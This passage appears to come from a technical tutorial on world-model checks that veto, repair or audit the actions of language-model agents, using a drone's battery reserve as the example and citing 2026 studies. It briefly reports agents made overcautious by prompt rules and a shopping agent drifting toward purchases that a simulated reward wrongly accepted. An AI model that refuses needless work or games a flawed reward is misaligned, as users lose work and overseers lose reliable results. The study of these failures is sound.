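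A cap on new requests is necessary because each new candidate is another chance for an impossible action to pass the check. Suppose the check misses each impossible action with a probability of 5 percent, independently of the others. If the language model proposes 15 impossible actions, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 percent.

### How much risk to accept

The limit in step 6 depends on what the operator would gain and lose. Suppose a successful errand is worth 1 and a stranded drone costs 9. If p is the chance of stranding, the expected value of flying is

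$$(1-p)\cdot 1-p\cdot 9=1-10p.$$

Staying at the depot is worth 0, so flying is worthwhile only if p is below 0.1. More generally, if success is worth G, failure costs L and the fallback is worth v₀, the limit is

$$p^{*}=\frac{G-v_0}{G+L}.$$

A good alternative makes the limit stricter. If the drone can recharge and fly the errand later, and the operator values that option at 0.5, the limit falls from 0.1 to 0.05.

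Now suppose the drone has 60 units of charge and must land with at least 10, which leaves 50 for the errand. The language model gives a far errand a score of 0.92 and a near one 0.90. The far errand uses 55 units on average and the near one 38, both with a standard deviation of 6. If consumption follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the chance of using more than 50 units is

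$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-50}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This gives Φ(0.83) for the far errand and Φ(−2) for the near one.

| Errand | Score | Average use | Chance of a violation | Expected value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.92 | 55 | 0.80 | −7.0 | Veto |
| Near | 0.90 | 38 | 0.02 | 0.77 | Fly |

Without the check, the drone would fly the far errand because its score is 0.02 higher. The calculation is cautious in that it counts every landing with less than 10 units left as a stranding. But the far errand would fail the check even with no reserve, because it has a 20 percent chance of needing more than the full 60 units.

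### How many rollouts to run

The normal distribution gives these chances directly, but most world models have no such formula, so the program has to count violations. Suppose it runs 20 rollouts and sees none. If the true chance were exactly 0.1, this would still happen with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. Twenty clean rollouts therefore can't establish with 95 percent confidence that the chance is below 0.1. The number n needed must satisfy

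$$0.9^{\,n}\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9}\approx 28.4.$$

It takes 29 clean rollouts, which a candidate with a true chance of 0.1 would produce only 4.7 percent of the time.

The near errand has a true violation chance of 0.023, so about half the time at least one of its 29 rollouts contains a violation and the program wrongly vetoes it. Running more rollouts and allowing a few violations reduces these false vetoes at the same confidence level.

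| Violations allowed | Rollouts needed | Chance that the near errand passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 51% |
| 1 | 46 | 72% |
| 2 | 61 | 84% |
| 4 | 89 | 95% |

The builder must choose a row in advance. If the program keeps adding rollouts until a candidate passes, it will approve risky actions more than 5 percent of the time. But it can stop the test early once a candidate exceeds the allowed number of violations. Under the last row, the far errand would fail after about six rollouts on average.

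Running 89 rollouts takes a fraction of a second when the world model is a short program, but it may be impractical when a language model has to write out every step.

More rollouts reduce only the sampling error, and they can't correct a faulty world model. Suppose the model underestimates average consumption by 25 percent. It then predicts that the far errand will use 41.25 units instead of 55, and the estimated chance of a violation becomes

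$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{41.25-50}{6}\right)\approx 0.07.$$

That is below the limit, so the far errand passes, although its true chance is 0.80. More rollouts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

A safety margin can protect against this error, but it can also cause unnecessary vetoes. Dividing every predicted consumption by 0.75 would restore the correct figure of 55. But if the model was accurate, the same margin would raise the near errand's figure from 38 to 50.7, and the program would veto it. A separate plausibility test can catch some errors without such a margin. The marine planner, for example, rejected any new plan that was suspiciously short.

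### Penalising a violation instead of vetoing it

In their survey of text world models, Li and colleagues order checks by how strongly they intervene. The mildest accepts or rejects a single action, a stronger one ranks several candidates, and the strongest makes the agent generate new actions when none is good enough. Any check that ranks candidates must either remove an action that breaks a limit or lower its score.

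In the drone's case, subtracting the chance of a violation from each score gives 0.12 for the far errand and 0.88 for the near one, so the drone correctly chooses the near one. But if the far errand is the only candidate, the drone takes off despite the score of 0.12. It would also choose the far errand if the dispatcher raised that errand's original score to 2 because the delivery was urgent.

A penalty that reflects the true loss from a stranding would avoid both mistakes, provided the scores were true values in the same units and staying put was an option. A language model's scores often don't meet the first condition. The limit of 0.1 doesn't depend on the scores, because it comes from the operator's figures for success and loss.

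Raj and Xiao (2026), in *SCOUT*, used a penalty to control a robot that has to uncover or move objects on a crowded shelf. The robot sees the shelf only from the front, so a neural network first estimates the positions and sizes of the objects, including hidden ones. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, suggests which objects to move and in which direction. The program adds a few moves based on geometry, and a tree search with a learned world model then simulates two moves ahead. The score of a rollout is

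$$V=\Delta_{\text{vis}}+\Delta_{\text{acc}}-0.25\,B-0.1\max(0,\Delta_{\text{block}})-I.$$

The first two terms are the gains in the target's visibility and reachability. B is the number of objects still in the way at the end, Δ_block is the change in that number, and I is 1 if the world model predicts an invalid move and 0 otherwise.

Because I is only one term in a sum, a large enough gain can outweigh it. An invalid move with predicted gains of 0.6 in both visibility and access, and nothing left in the way, scores 0.2 and beats a valid move that scores 0.1.

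Between 3.2 and 6.4 percent of the robot's actions were invalid, depending on the task. Raj and Xiao count an action as invalid when its predicted result breaks a geometric limit, so a veto based on the same prediction would have removed these actions. A penalty is reasonable for an invalid action that does nothing and wastes one of the robot's 12 actions. But the invalid actions in the training data also include severe collisions, which are better suited to a veto.

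The system succeeded in 80.8 percent of simulated tasks, but only 74.6 percent without the language model's suggestions, so the suggestions helped even though the search made the final choice. When Raj and Xiao replaced the world model with one that predicts how clouds of 3D points move, success fell from 80.8 to 72.8 percent.

Looking two moves ahead was enough for this task. Success was 70.6 percent with one move, 80.8 with two, 81.5 with three and 81.1 with four. A battery check, by contrast, has to run to the end of the mission.

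The simulated moves sometimes went better than the real ones, and in 7.0 percent of episodes the system predicted success but failed. In these tests, the robot looked at the shelf only once, at the start. When it looked again after every move, success rose to 86.3 percent, but the average time per episode rose from 10 to 24 seconds. On a real robot, the system succeeded in 12 of 20 trials. Three of the eight failures came from slipping or from objects that moved too little, which the rollouts had not predicted.

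### Repairing the plan

Some violations have an obvious remedy. If a robot is too far from a cup to grasp it, it should first go to the cup. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, built a household planner that makes such corrections without going back to the language model. Its world model is a graph G of the rooms, the objects and the robot, with links such as "inside" and "holding" and labels such as "open" and "washed". Each of the robot's nine kinds of action has preconditions and effects:

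$$f(G,a)=\begin{cases}\text{the graph after the effects of } a & \text{if the preconditions hold,}\\ \text{invalid} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The language model writes a complete plan, and the program applies the actions to the graph one by one until it reaches an invalid action or the end. If the action rules imply a correction, such as opening a cupboard before taking something out, the program inserts the missing action and retests the whole plan. It also checks whether the plan reaches the goal, closes everything it opens and turns off dangerous appliances. When the rules imply no correction, the program sends the error back to the language model, which gets a limited number of attempts, for example five.

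Wang and colleagues tested repair and feedback separately on 100 long household tasks with two small models. The table gives the share of successful plans and the average number of requests to the language model.

| Method | Success, Qwen3-4B | Requests | Success, Qwen3-8B | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan as written | 21.8% | 1.0 | 41.2% | 1.0 |
| Feedback to the language model only | 55.4% | 3.4 | 76.4% | 2.7 |
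| Repair by the program only | 67.7% | 1.0 | 76.2% | 1.0 |
| Repair and feedback | 88.8% | 1.7 | 91.8% | 1.5 |

With the smaller model, repair worked better than feedback, probably because the model often failed to fix an error even when the error had been identified. With the larger model, the two methods were about equally successful, but repair needed far fewer requests.

Repair can't replace the language model entirely. A planner that worked only from the difference between the current and desired graphs succeeded on 60.2 percent of 500 instructions that each combined several tasks. It failed on every instruction that required an appliance, because the graph difference for a clean plate doesn't include running the dishwasher. The full system, with Qwen3-8B writing the plans, succeeded on 92.6 percent.

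The check also helped stronger models a lot. On 100 of the combined instructions, it raised the success rate from 24.6 to 99.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 38.6 to 99.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. It added almost no planning time, so even these models were making mistakes that a simple program could quickly find and usually fix.

These results concern logical preconditions. The graph doesn't represent battery charge or geometry, so a grasp beyond the robot's reach would pass the check. A drone planner could add charge to the state and insert a charging stop when the charge is too low to finish the plan. The detour would use charge and time, which is another reason to test the whole plan after each repair. If no charger is within reach, the planner has to reject the far errand.

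The published algorithm has no step for rejecting a task. If every plan still fails after the last request, the program executes one anyway. A builder who uses it for a drone should add the fallback from step 8.

### Asking for new candidates

If no candidate survives and none can be repaired, the agent can ask for new ones. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a web-browsing agent, WAC. It proposes several actions, describes the page each would lead to, and rates each predicted result as 0 (the action fails), 0.5 (it partly completes the task) or 1 (it completes the task). If even the highest rating is below a threshold, WAC generates more actions, using the rejected ones and the reasons for their low ratings as feedback. It keeps the best of the old candidates alongside the new ones.

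The gains were small. WAC completed 24.5 percent of 233 tasks on one benchmark, compared with 22.7 percent for WebDreamer, which simulates actions but has no step for requesting new ones. On a second benchmark of 300 tasks, the figures were 16.0 and 14.7 percent. Each difference is about four tasks. WAC also sometimes uses guidance from its world model before it proposes an action, so the correction loop may not account for the whole gain. In a 56-task test of the separate parts, adding the loop to WebDreamer raised success from 32.1 to 33.9 percent, a difference of one task.

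One reason may be that WAC relies on self-simulation, with the same vision-language model proposing the actions, predicting their results and rating them. The rating also combines progress with risk, so a low rating isn't a clear reason for a veto, since the action may be harmless but useless.

Shen and colleagues criticise earlier agents for having to act even when no candidate is adequate. Yet after the maximum number of rounds, WAC executes the highest-rated action it has found, however low the rating. An extra click on a website usually does little harm, but a drone with the same rule would eventually fly its highest-rated errand even if it could not get home.

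### Keeping within a budget when actions can fail

An agent that pays for data or software tools has a limited budget, much like a battery, but failed attempts make the total cost uncertain. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces INTENT, which checks each tool call before the agent pays for it. Liu and colleagues began with a simpler version that simulates the rest of the task once and accepts the call if the total fits the budget. They warn that a single lucky rollout can underestimate the cost. A search that finds the answer on the first try in the simulation may need several paid attempts in reality.

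INTENT instead simulates a plan in which every call works, then adjusts the price of each call for possible failures. If a call succeeds with probability ρ and the agent repeats it until it works, the average number of attempts is 1/ρ. With B for the remaining budget, c_k for the price of call k and ρ_k for its predicted chance of success, the program accepts the next call, number t, if

$$c_t\le B\qquad\text{and}\qquad \gamma\sum_{k\ge t}\frac{c_k}{\rho_k}\le B.$$

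Suppose 50 units remain. One call in the plan uses 10 units and works half the time, and another uses 20 and works 80 percent of the time. The plan is expected to use 10/0.5 + 20/0.8 = 20 + 25 = 45 units, so the program accepts it if γ is 1.

The factor γ sets how cautious the check is. Liu and colleagues used 0.5 in their experiments, which allows plans estimated to use up to twice the remaining budget. They consider the estimate pessimistic because an agent may learn from a failed call and do better on the next attempt.

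Even with γ set to 1, the rule compares the average cost with the budget, so it doesn't limit the chance of running over. Suppose the only call costs 10 per attempt and works half the time, and the budget is 20. The expected cost is exactly 20, but there is a 25 percent chance that both attempts the budget allows will fail. A check for a drone should directly estimate the chance of exceeding the budget.

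Liu and colleagues tested the method on 765 tasks with a budget of 50 and tool prices between 5 and 50. They ran the agent on GPT-4.1 mini and on GPT-5 nano, and used GPT-4.1 mini to judge whether the agent had solved each task.

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | Within budget | GPT-5 nano: solved | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No price information | 19.1% | 34.5% | 18.1% | 24.7% |
| Prices and spending in the prompt | 30.9% | 67.2% | 48.5% | 87.6% |
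| Single-rollout check | 58.9% | 100% | 71.4% | 100% |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% | 100% |

GPT-4.1 mini still went over budget on about a third of the tasks when it was told the prices and how much it had spent. Every method that blocked unaffordable calls stayed within budget, including three older ones without a world model, because this only requires comparing the next price with the money left. The older methods solved at most 53.0 percent of the tasks with GPT-4.1 mini and 57.7 percent with GPT-5 nano. The world model therefore contributed by helping the agent finish before the money ran out.

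This also shows why a drone needs a stricter rule. A drone without enough energy to fly home is stranded, which is worse than the incomplete answer an agent gives when it can't make another tool call.

INTENT has another rule that would be dangerous for a drone. If the agent repeats a call immediately after it is rejected, the program accepts the call without a new rollout, as long as the remaining budget covers that one call. Liu and colleagues treat the repetition as strong evidence that the call is necessary. With an overconfident scorer, repetition may show only that the scorer is still wrong. The far errand would pass on the second request, because the drone has enough energy for the flight out.

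### Using predictions to reject plans but not to approve them

A wrong prediction does the most damage when it leads the agent to approve an impossible plan. To prevent this, the method in *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) keeps observed facts separate from the world model's predictions. The agent may use a prediction to discard a plan, but it needs observed facts, or conclusions that follow from them, to approve one.

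Suppose several plans depend on whether an apple is in the fridge. The world model gives a probability μ that it is there and a measure σ of its own uncertainty. The agent goes to look if μ is close to 0.5 or σ is above a threshold. Otherwise it accepts the prediction for now and discards the plans that contradict it. Before the agent commits to one of the remaining plans, a separate program checks that plan's preconditions and goal using only observed facts.

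If that program's rules are correct, only errors in the observations can make an approved plan infeasible. Let Q be the set of facts that the agent has checked since the start, and let ε(q) be the highest possible chance that fact q is wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is no more than the sum of the individual chances, so

$$P(\text{plan is feasible})\ge 1-\sum_{q\in Q}\varepsilon(q).$$

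If six facts are checked, each with an error rate of at most 1 percent, the plan has at least a 94 percent probability of being feasible. This bound doesn't depend on the accuracy of the world model, but a bad prediction can still cause a false veto, which may discard the only plan that would have worked.

In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, the method succeeded in 98.7 percent of 134 tasks, compared with 98.3 percent for the best earlier agent, a difference of less than one task. The system learned from failures over repeated rounds, and its success rate in the first round was 88 percent.

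Without the final check, the agent committed to plans based on the world model's predictions, and its failure rate rose from 2 to 9 percent. The rate rose only to 4 percent when Qu kept the final check but removed the rule for deciding when to look.

Qu's method suits facts that the agent can observe before it acts, such as the contents of a fridge. The drone can measure its charge, its load and the wind at the depot, but it can't observe the wind it will meet on the flight home, so a battery check has to rely partly on prediction. The builder can still follow the principle by using measurements wherever they exist and keeping the language model's guesses out of the energy calculation. The guarantee then also depends on how accurate the consumption model is.

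### Fewer invalid actions need not mean more completed tasks

An agent can avoid every invalid action by never acting, so counting the invalid actions a check prevents isn't enough to evaluate it. *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both invalid actions and completed tasks. Its agent, which runs on GPT-4o, keeps outlines of successful runs in one memory to guide its progress, and short programs in another to check whether an action is possible.

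A language model writes these programs by comparing actions that failed with actions that worked in 50 training tasks. To prevent false vetoes, Wen and colleagues discard any program that would have blocked an action known to work. From the rest, they repeatedly choose the one that catches the most failures not already covered. The chosen programs can still block valid actions in new situations. By the calculation used for the rollouts, a program that allows all of 29 independent valid actions could still block almost 10 percent of valid actions in general.

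Across all 134 ALFWorld tasks, removing the checking programs lowered the success rate from 94.8 to 85.8 percent and raised the share of invalid actions from 11.8 to 26.3 percent. Wen and colleagues then compared different forms of the rules on 50 of these tasks.

| Form of the rules | Tasks completed | Invalid actions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 21.63% | 20.90 |
| Written in the prompt | 84% | 12.11% | 18.16 |
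| Checking programs | 94% | 11.00% | 16.18 |
| Prompt and checking programs | 92% | 4.66% | 16.32 |

Using both forms gave by far the fewest invalid actions, but the agent completed one task fewer than with the checking programs alone. Rules in the prompt nearly halved the share of invalid actions compared with no rules, yet the agent completed two fewer tasks. Wen and colleagues suggest that rules in the prompt can make the agent too cautious. The results show that a large drop in invalid actions can bring no gain in completed tasks. They don't prove that stricter rules did harm, because differences of one or two tasks could be due to chance.

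The better choice depends on how much harm an invalid action can do, as it did with the notes beside each action in the earlier household test. If an invalid action could destroy a drone, cutting the rate of such actions from 11.00 to 4.66 percent would easily justify completing one fewer task in 50.

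## Testing the checker, and how it fails

More rollouts can't correct a faulty world model. To find the fault, the operator has to compare the model's predictions with real outcomes, especially for actions that failed.

### An audit procedure

The operator should run this audit before relying on the check, and again whenever the world model, the agent or the working conditions change:

1. Collect actions with known outcomes, including many failures. Include paired cases, such as the same errand at 60 and 40 percent charge.
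2. Run the complete check on each action, with the horizon, number of rollouts and risk limit that the agent will use.
3. Count missed violations as a share of the infeasible actions, and false vetoes as a share of the feasible ones.
4. Report both rates separately for actions close to the limit.
5. Repeat the test in conditions that the training data didn't cover, such as heavier loads and stronger headwinds, and on actions that the agent itself proposes.
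6. Test the predictions of rare events that decide the outcome, such as a sudden drop in battery voltage.
7. Run the whole agent with and without the check from the same starting states, and compare both the tasks it completes and the limits it breaks.

To avoid losing a drone when an errand in the audit fails, the operator can fly the errand's distance in circles above the depot, with the same load, and land when the charge reaches the reserve. If the drone has to land before covering the distance, the errand was infeasible. If the check catches every one of 59 such errands, the operator can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent of errands like these, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

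Cases near the limit need their own figures, because a poor model can still do well on easy cases. Suppose the check compares one estimate of consumption with the limit, and the estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 units. An errand that exceeds the limit by 10 units would pass about once in 2,300 times, while one that exceeds it by 1 unit would pass 37 percent of the time. If most of the infeasible errands in the audit were far over the limit, the check would appear to miss almost nothing.

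A single accuracy figure is also misleading. Suppose 10 percent of the candidates are infeasible, and the check is right about 90 percent of the infeasible ones and 90 percent of the feasible ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, the results are:

| | Vetoed | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Feasible | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Half of the checker's vetoes are wrong, but it is still useful because only 1.2 percent of the actions it approves are infeasible, compared with 10 percent of the original candidates. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this improvement, since the checker is right 90 percent of the time and so is a program that approves everything.

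If π is the share of candidates that are infeasible, d the share of those that the check catches, and f the share of feasible candidates that it vetoes, then the share of vetoes that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)f}{(1-\pi)f+\pi d}.$$

If only 1 percent of candidates were infeasible, 92 percent of the same check's vetoes would be wrong. In the original example, the builder would have to reduce f from 10 percent to about 1.1 percent for only 10 percent of vetoes to be wrong. That may not be worth the effort if the agent usually has another good errand to choose.

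### Errors over a long rollout

Testing single steps isn't enough, because a rollout contains many chances for error. If a world model predicts each step correctly 98 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the share of 30-step rollouts with no error is

$$0.98^{30}\approx 0.55.$$

For 95 percent of the rollouts to be free of error, the model would have to be right on 99.83 percent of steps.

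The 55 percent figure assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster in a few unusual situations, more than 55 percent of the rollouts will be clean, but those situations may be the dangerous ones. An early mistake can also cause later ones, since the model uses its own output as the next starting state. This doesn't change the share of clean rollouts, which depends only on when the first error occurs, but it adds errors to the rollouts that already have one.

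An error of a metre in the drone's predicted position rarely changes the verdict of a battery check, but predicting a landing at the wrong site can. The audit therefore has to compare verdicts at the full horizon as well as predictions at each step. Observing the real state after every action and starting a new rollout from there limits how far errors can build up, but it doesn't help once the drone has passed the point where it can turn back.

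### Why average prediction error is a poor test

Developers often judge a world model by its average prediction error. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tested this practice in a small grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter for the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent carries the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe distractions, such as a colour and two irrelevant moving objects.

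The researchers added random errors to the true rules' predictions, either mainly to the numbers that matter or only to the distractions. Two of the resulting models had almost the same average error, 0.151 and 0.152. A planner reached the goal in 97 percent of runs with the first model, whose added errors were all in the distractions, and in 37 percent with the second, whose added errors were mainly in the numbers that matter.

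Their alternative measure is *decision-relevant prediction error*, which gives each number j in the state a weight w_j and sets the weight to zero if the number doesn't affect the decision:

$$\mathrm{DRPE}=\mathbb E\left[\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2\right].$$

H is the number of steps in the rollout, ŝ is the predicted state and s is the true state. Across 55 models, this measure had a rank correlation of −0.84 with planning success, compared with −0.25 for the ordinary average. In a set of 24 models, equal weights on the six relevant numbers worked as well as carefully graded weights, so it was enough to know which numbers mattered.

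Which prediction errors matter depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues made the colour determine which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard, the success rate of a model with errors in the colour fell from 97 to 82 percent. Another model stayed at 97 percent, even though its average error was slightly higher. Similarly, a drone model with poor wind predictions might be adequate for short errands but useless for the farm.

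Small errors in the relevant numbers did no harm because the planner rounded positions to the nearest cell. Success collapsed once the errors were large enough to put the agent in the wrong cell, and it fell further the more steps the planner looked ahead. In a battery check, the spare charge determines how much error is tolerable, as the cell size did here. An error of 2 units can change the result for an errand that leaves 1 unit to spare, but not for one that leaves 12.

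The new measure also misses some failures. One neural network was trained on random actions, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. When the agent did pick it up, the network predicted a value of 0.19 for "carrying the key", below the 0.5 needed to open the door. The planner therefore treated the door as impassable and failed every time, although the network's average errors were small. Another network, trained only on the six relevant numbers, had the lowest decision-relevant error of its group but succeeded in only 4 percent of runs, because its rollouts drifted into states unlike its training data.

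Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the error for each part of the state, for a given task and planning depth, and testing critical events separately. Success rose from 75 to 79 percent when training gave extra weight to picking up the key and opening the door, but the difference could be due to chance. They tried to estimate the weights from data and failed, so someone has to know in advance what the decision depends on. All of this comes from one grid world of 64 cells.

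In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a larger environment. They trained shopping agents inside a language model that simulates the online shop WebShop. The simulator also predicted whether each purchase met the request, and that prediction was the agent's reward. When they replayed 9,216 simulated attempts in the real WebShop, they found that the simulator had mislabelled between 4.4 and 14.0 percent of them, depending on the stage and method of training.

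Most of the errors were false successes, which correspond to missed violations. When the agent trained only in the simulator, they rose from 37 to 131 per 1,024 attempts between the 30th and the 75th update, while false failures stayed between 8 and 12. The agent had evidently drifted towards purchases that the simulator wrongly accepted. An audit of the agent's early behaviour would have missed most of this, which is a reason to repeat the audit after training. In ALFWorld, false failures were more common (97, compared with 45 false successes), so the operator can't assume which kind of error will be more common.

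The harm from an error also depended on the attempts around it. The training method, GRPO, compares eight attempts at the same task. With r_i as the reward for attempt i, and μ and σ as the average and standard deviation of the eight rewards, each attempt gets the signal

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

If the simulator wrongly accepts all eight attempts, the rewards are equal and the method sets every signal to zero, so the agent learns nothing false. If it accepts only two attempts of equal length, one of them wrongly, both get a signal of +1.73, which strongly encourages the agent to repeat them. With the correct label, the bad attempt would get −0.38, which mildly discourages it.

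Mao and colleagues propose running real tests on the groups where a correction would probably change these signals most. When they checked a quarter of the groups this way, the agent succeeded on 61.0 percent of 200 test tasks, compared with 53.5 percent when they picked the groups at random. Checking the groups most likely to contain errors gave 59.5 percent, only three fewer tasks than the best result. These figures come from one training run for each method, and the selection program needed 13,248 labelled attempts beforehand. A drone operator with few test flights can apply the same idea by test-flying the errands where a modest error would reverse the verdict.

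### World models that predict success for failing actions

World models for robots often learn from recordings of successful demonstrations, so their training data may contain few failed actions. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested what such models predict when an action should fail. They took a scene and an action that works in it, then changed only the action in one of six ways, such as gripping too weakly, letting go too early or overshooting the object. Each world model then generated a video of the result, and a vision-language model judged whether the video showed the expected failure.

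They define *optimism bias* as the share of failing actions for which the model predicts success. If v̂⁻ is the video predicted for a failing action, and Y is 1 when a video shows success and 0 otherwise, then

$$\mathrm{OB}=\mathbb E\bigl[Y(\hat v^{-})\bigr].$$

This is the missed-violation rate of a check that treats the video as accurate. The table covers seven of the twelve configurations. "Extra training" means further training on recordings of one humanoid robot, mostly of successful attempts.

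| World model | Normal tasks completed in the video | Failures shown as failures |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | 14% | 48.7% |
| DreamDojo 2B, extra training | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo 14B | 18% | 12.8% |
| DreamDojo 14B, extra training | 92% | 12.8% |
| Wan 2.1 14B | 58% | 87.2% |
| Happy Horse | 96% | 56.4% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100% | 35.9% |

Extra training made the smaller DreamDojo model much better at showing normal tasks but much worse at showing failures. The larger model was no better at showing failures. Kling completed every normal task, so a developer who tested only actions that work would have ranked it first, but it showed only about a third of the failures.

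Wan 2.1 has the best score on failures, but it left 42 percent of normal tasks unfinished, so it may have gotten some failures right only because it seldom showed success. The two columns use different judging rules, so they can't be combined into one error rate. Nearly all the scores in the last column are multiples of 1/39, which suggests that each model was tested on about 39 failing actions. The automatic judges agreed with human labels on more than 85 percent of a separate set of examples. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the range from 12.8 to 87.2 percent is too wide for chance or judging errors to explain.

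Yang and colleagues suggest that the models combine a habit learned from the scene with weaker evidence from the action:

$$p(\hat v\mid o,a)\;\propto\;p_{\text{prior}}(\hat v\mid o)\;p_{\text{residual}}(\hat v\mid o,a),$$

where o is the starting image and a the action. If the scene favours success by 20 to 1 and the weak grip favours failure by 4 to 1, the model still favours success by 5 to 1. The chatbots that recommended walking to the car wash made a similar error.

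The proposed remedies are training data with more failures, training that contrasts a working action with a failing one in the same scene, and physical rules that exclude impossible motions. Yang and colleagues have not tested any of them.

A video also needs a program to judge it. According to *RoboProbe* (2026), vision-language judges recognize the general content of a scene but are weak at precise geometry, and they don't show where or when a violation occurs. A planner needs that information to repair a plan. Such a judge could also approve a video in which a gripper passes through the edge of a shelf.

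Even a perfect video model can't predict what the image doesn't determine. Two sealed boxes can look identical although one is empty and the other is too heavy to lift, and a model given only the picture has to make the same prediction for both. In 2026, researchers built benchmarks that keep the visible scene fixed while varying the hidden physics, and found that such models may recommend infeasible actions or certify unsafe ones. They propose using the simplest physical model that preserves the differences relevant to each question, and estimating hidden quantities such as mass and friction separately. They support this proposal with demonstrations on questions that existing systems got wrong.

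For the drone, the hidden quantity might be the battery's age. Two drones can both show 40 percent charge, yet the one with the older battery delivers less energy. A short hover test before the mission would reveal some of the difference, and the random draws in the rollouts have to account for the rest.

### Choosing between simulated futures

An accurate prediction doesn't help choose an action if the score attached to it ranks the actions badly. Yuan and colleagues tested this with a *world action model*, which generates an action, an image of its expected result and an estimate of its value. They executed 16 candidate actions from each of 48 states. Choosing at random succeeded 68.9 percent of the time. Choosing a successful candidate whenever there was one would have raised that to 79.2 percent.

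None of the three scores tested on these futures beat a random choice. In the six states where some candidates worked and others failed, the area under the ROC curve was 0.54 for the model's own value estimate and 0.40 for both image similarity and a vision-language model's judgement of progress. Six states from three runs are too few to show that any of these differs from chance (0.5). In the later test with 64 states, choosing by the value estimate succeeded 51.6 percent of the time, compared with 50.2 percent for a random choice and 59.4 percent for the best possible choice.

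Part of that best possible gain was unattainable because it came from luck in the later steps. After each candidate, the robot continued with a policy that involves chance. If 16 identical actions each succeed half the time, independently, at least one will almost certainly work, but there is no way to tell in advance which one. The same effect inflates the highest of many noisy scores.

*How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (Gao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) separated luck from quality by continuing several times from each candidate. With one continuation each, the gain was 12.3 percentage points, close to the earlier result. When candidates were chosen by three continuations and scored on a fourth, only 9 percent of the apparent gain remained. Three outcomes measure a candidate's quality only roughly, so this is a low estimate. In tests of three models with 17 continuations per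 candidate, between 24 and 66 percent of the apparent gain was real.

After 16 steps, the robot's hand typically ended up within 4 millimetres of the same place whichever candidate it followed. Because the candidates differed so little, the near-chance rankings are weak evidence against the scores.

To get candidates that really differed, Gao and colleagues moved the planned action by about 2 to 10 centimetres in various directions. On these, between 67 and 95 percent of the apparent gain was real. The model's value estimate still failed to rank them, with an average rank correlation of 0.01 with the outcomes. A simple probe trained on the model's internal representation of the predicted future reached 0.19, and a probe on the real future reached 0.15, so the prediction contained some useful information that was missing from the value estimate. The value estimate did separate promising states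 from hopeless ones well, with a ROC area of 0.90, so a test that pooled all states would have made it look reliable.

The remedy uses two trained programs. The first predicts whether the robot's planned action will fail. Only if it predicts failure does the system simulate twelve shifted versions of the action, and the second program, the selector, picks one. This raised success from 76.9 to 81.6 percent on familiar tasks and from 62.6 to 69.8 percent on tasks absent from the selector's training. In a test of single decisions, the selector's choice raised success by 2.0 points, while a random shift lowered it by 1.9. On familiar tasks, a selector that used only the current scene and the direction of the shift did almost as well as the full one, so the simulated futures may have added little there.

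### A bound on the loss from a bad choice

When a system picks a poor action, the fault may lie in the candidate actions, the world model or the judge. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) derives a formula that separates these sources of error for a robot planner. In this system, a vision-language model proposes a goal for the robot's hand, and a world model generates a video of the movement. The vision-language model uses the video to correct the goal. The program then simulates several goals near the corrected one, and the vision-language model picks the best video.

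Let a* be the best possible action, â the chosen one and Q the true action value. The loss in a single decision satisfies

$$Q(a^*)-Q(\hat a)\;\lesssim\; h_{\text{loc}}N^{-1/d}+\bigl[\varepsilon_{\text{prop}}-h_{\text{glob}}-h_{\text{loc}}\bigr]_+ +\varepsilon_{\text{eval}}+\varepsilon_{\text{WM}}+\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}.$$

The sign ≲ means "at most, apart from constant factors", and [x]₊ equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. N is the number of nearby goals that the program simulates, d is the number of dimensions it searches, h_glob is the largest correction the vision-language model can make, and h_loc is the radius of the final search.

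| Term | Source of the loss |
|---|---|
| $h_{\text{loc}}N^{-1/d}$ | The best action lies between the candidates that the program tried |
| $[\varepsilon_{\text{prop}}-h_{\text{glob}}-h_{\text{loc}}]_+$ | The first proposal is so far from the best action that neither the correction nor the search can reach it |
| $\varepsilon_{\text{eval}}$ | The vision-language model makes a poor correction even when the video is accurate |
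| $\varepsilon_{\text{WM}}$ | An inaccurate video misleads the correction or the final choice |
| $\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}$ | The vision-language model doesn't pick the best of the simulated results |

Simulating more candidates reduces only the first term of the bound, and does so slowly. In a three-dimensional search, going from 8 candidates to 64 halves that term. Once the last three terms are larger than the first, adding candidates hardly improves the bound.

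The effect of the world model on the final choice takes one line to derive. Suppose its video misstates the value of any candidate by at most e. Write Q_WM for the value according to the video and b for the truly best of the N candidates. Then

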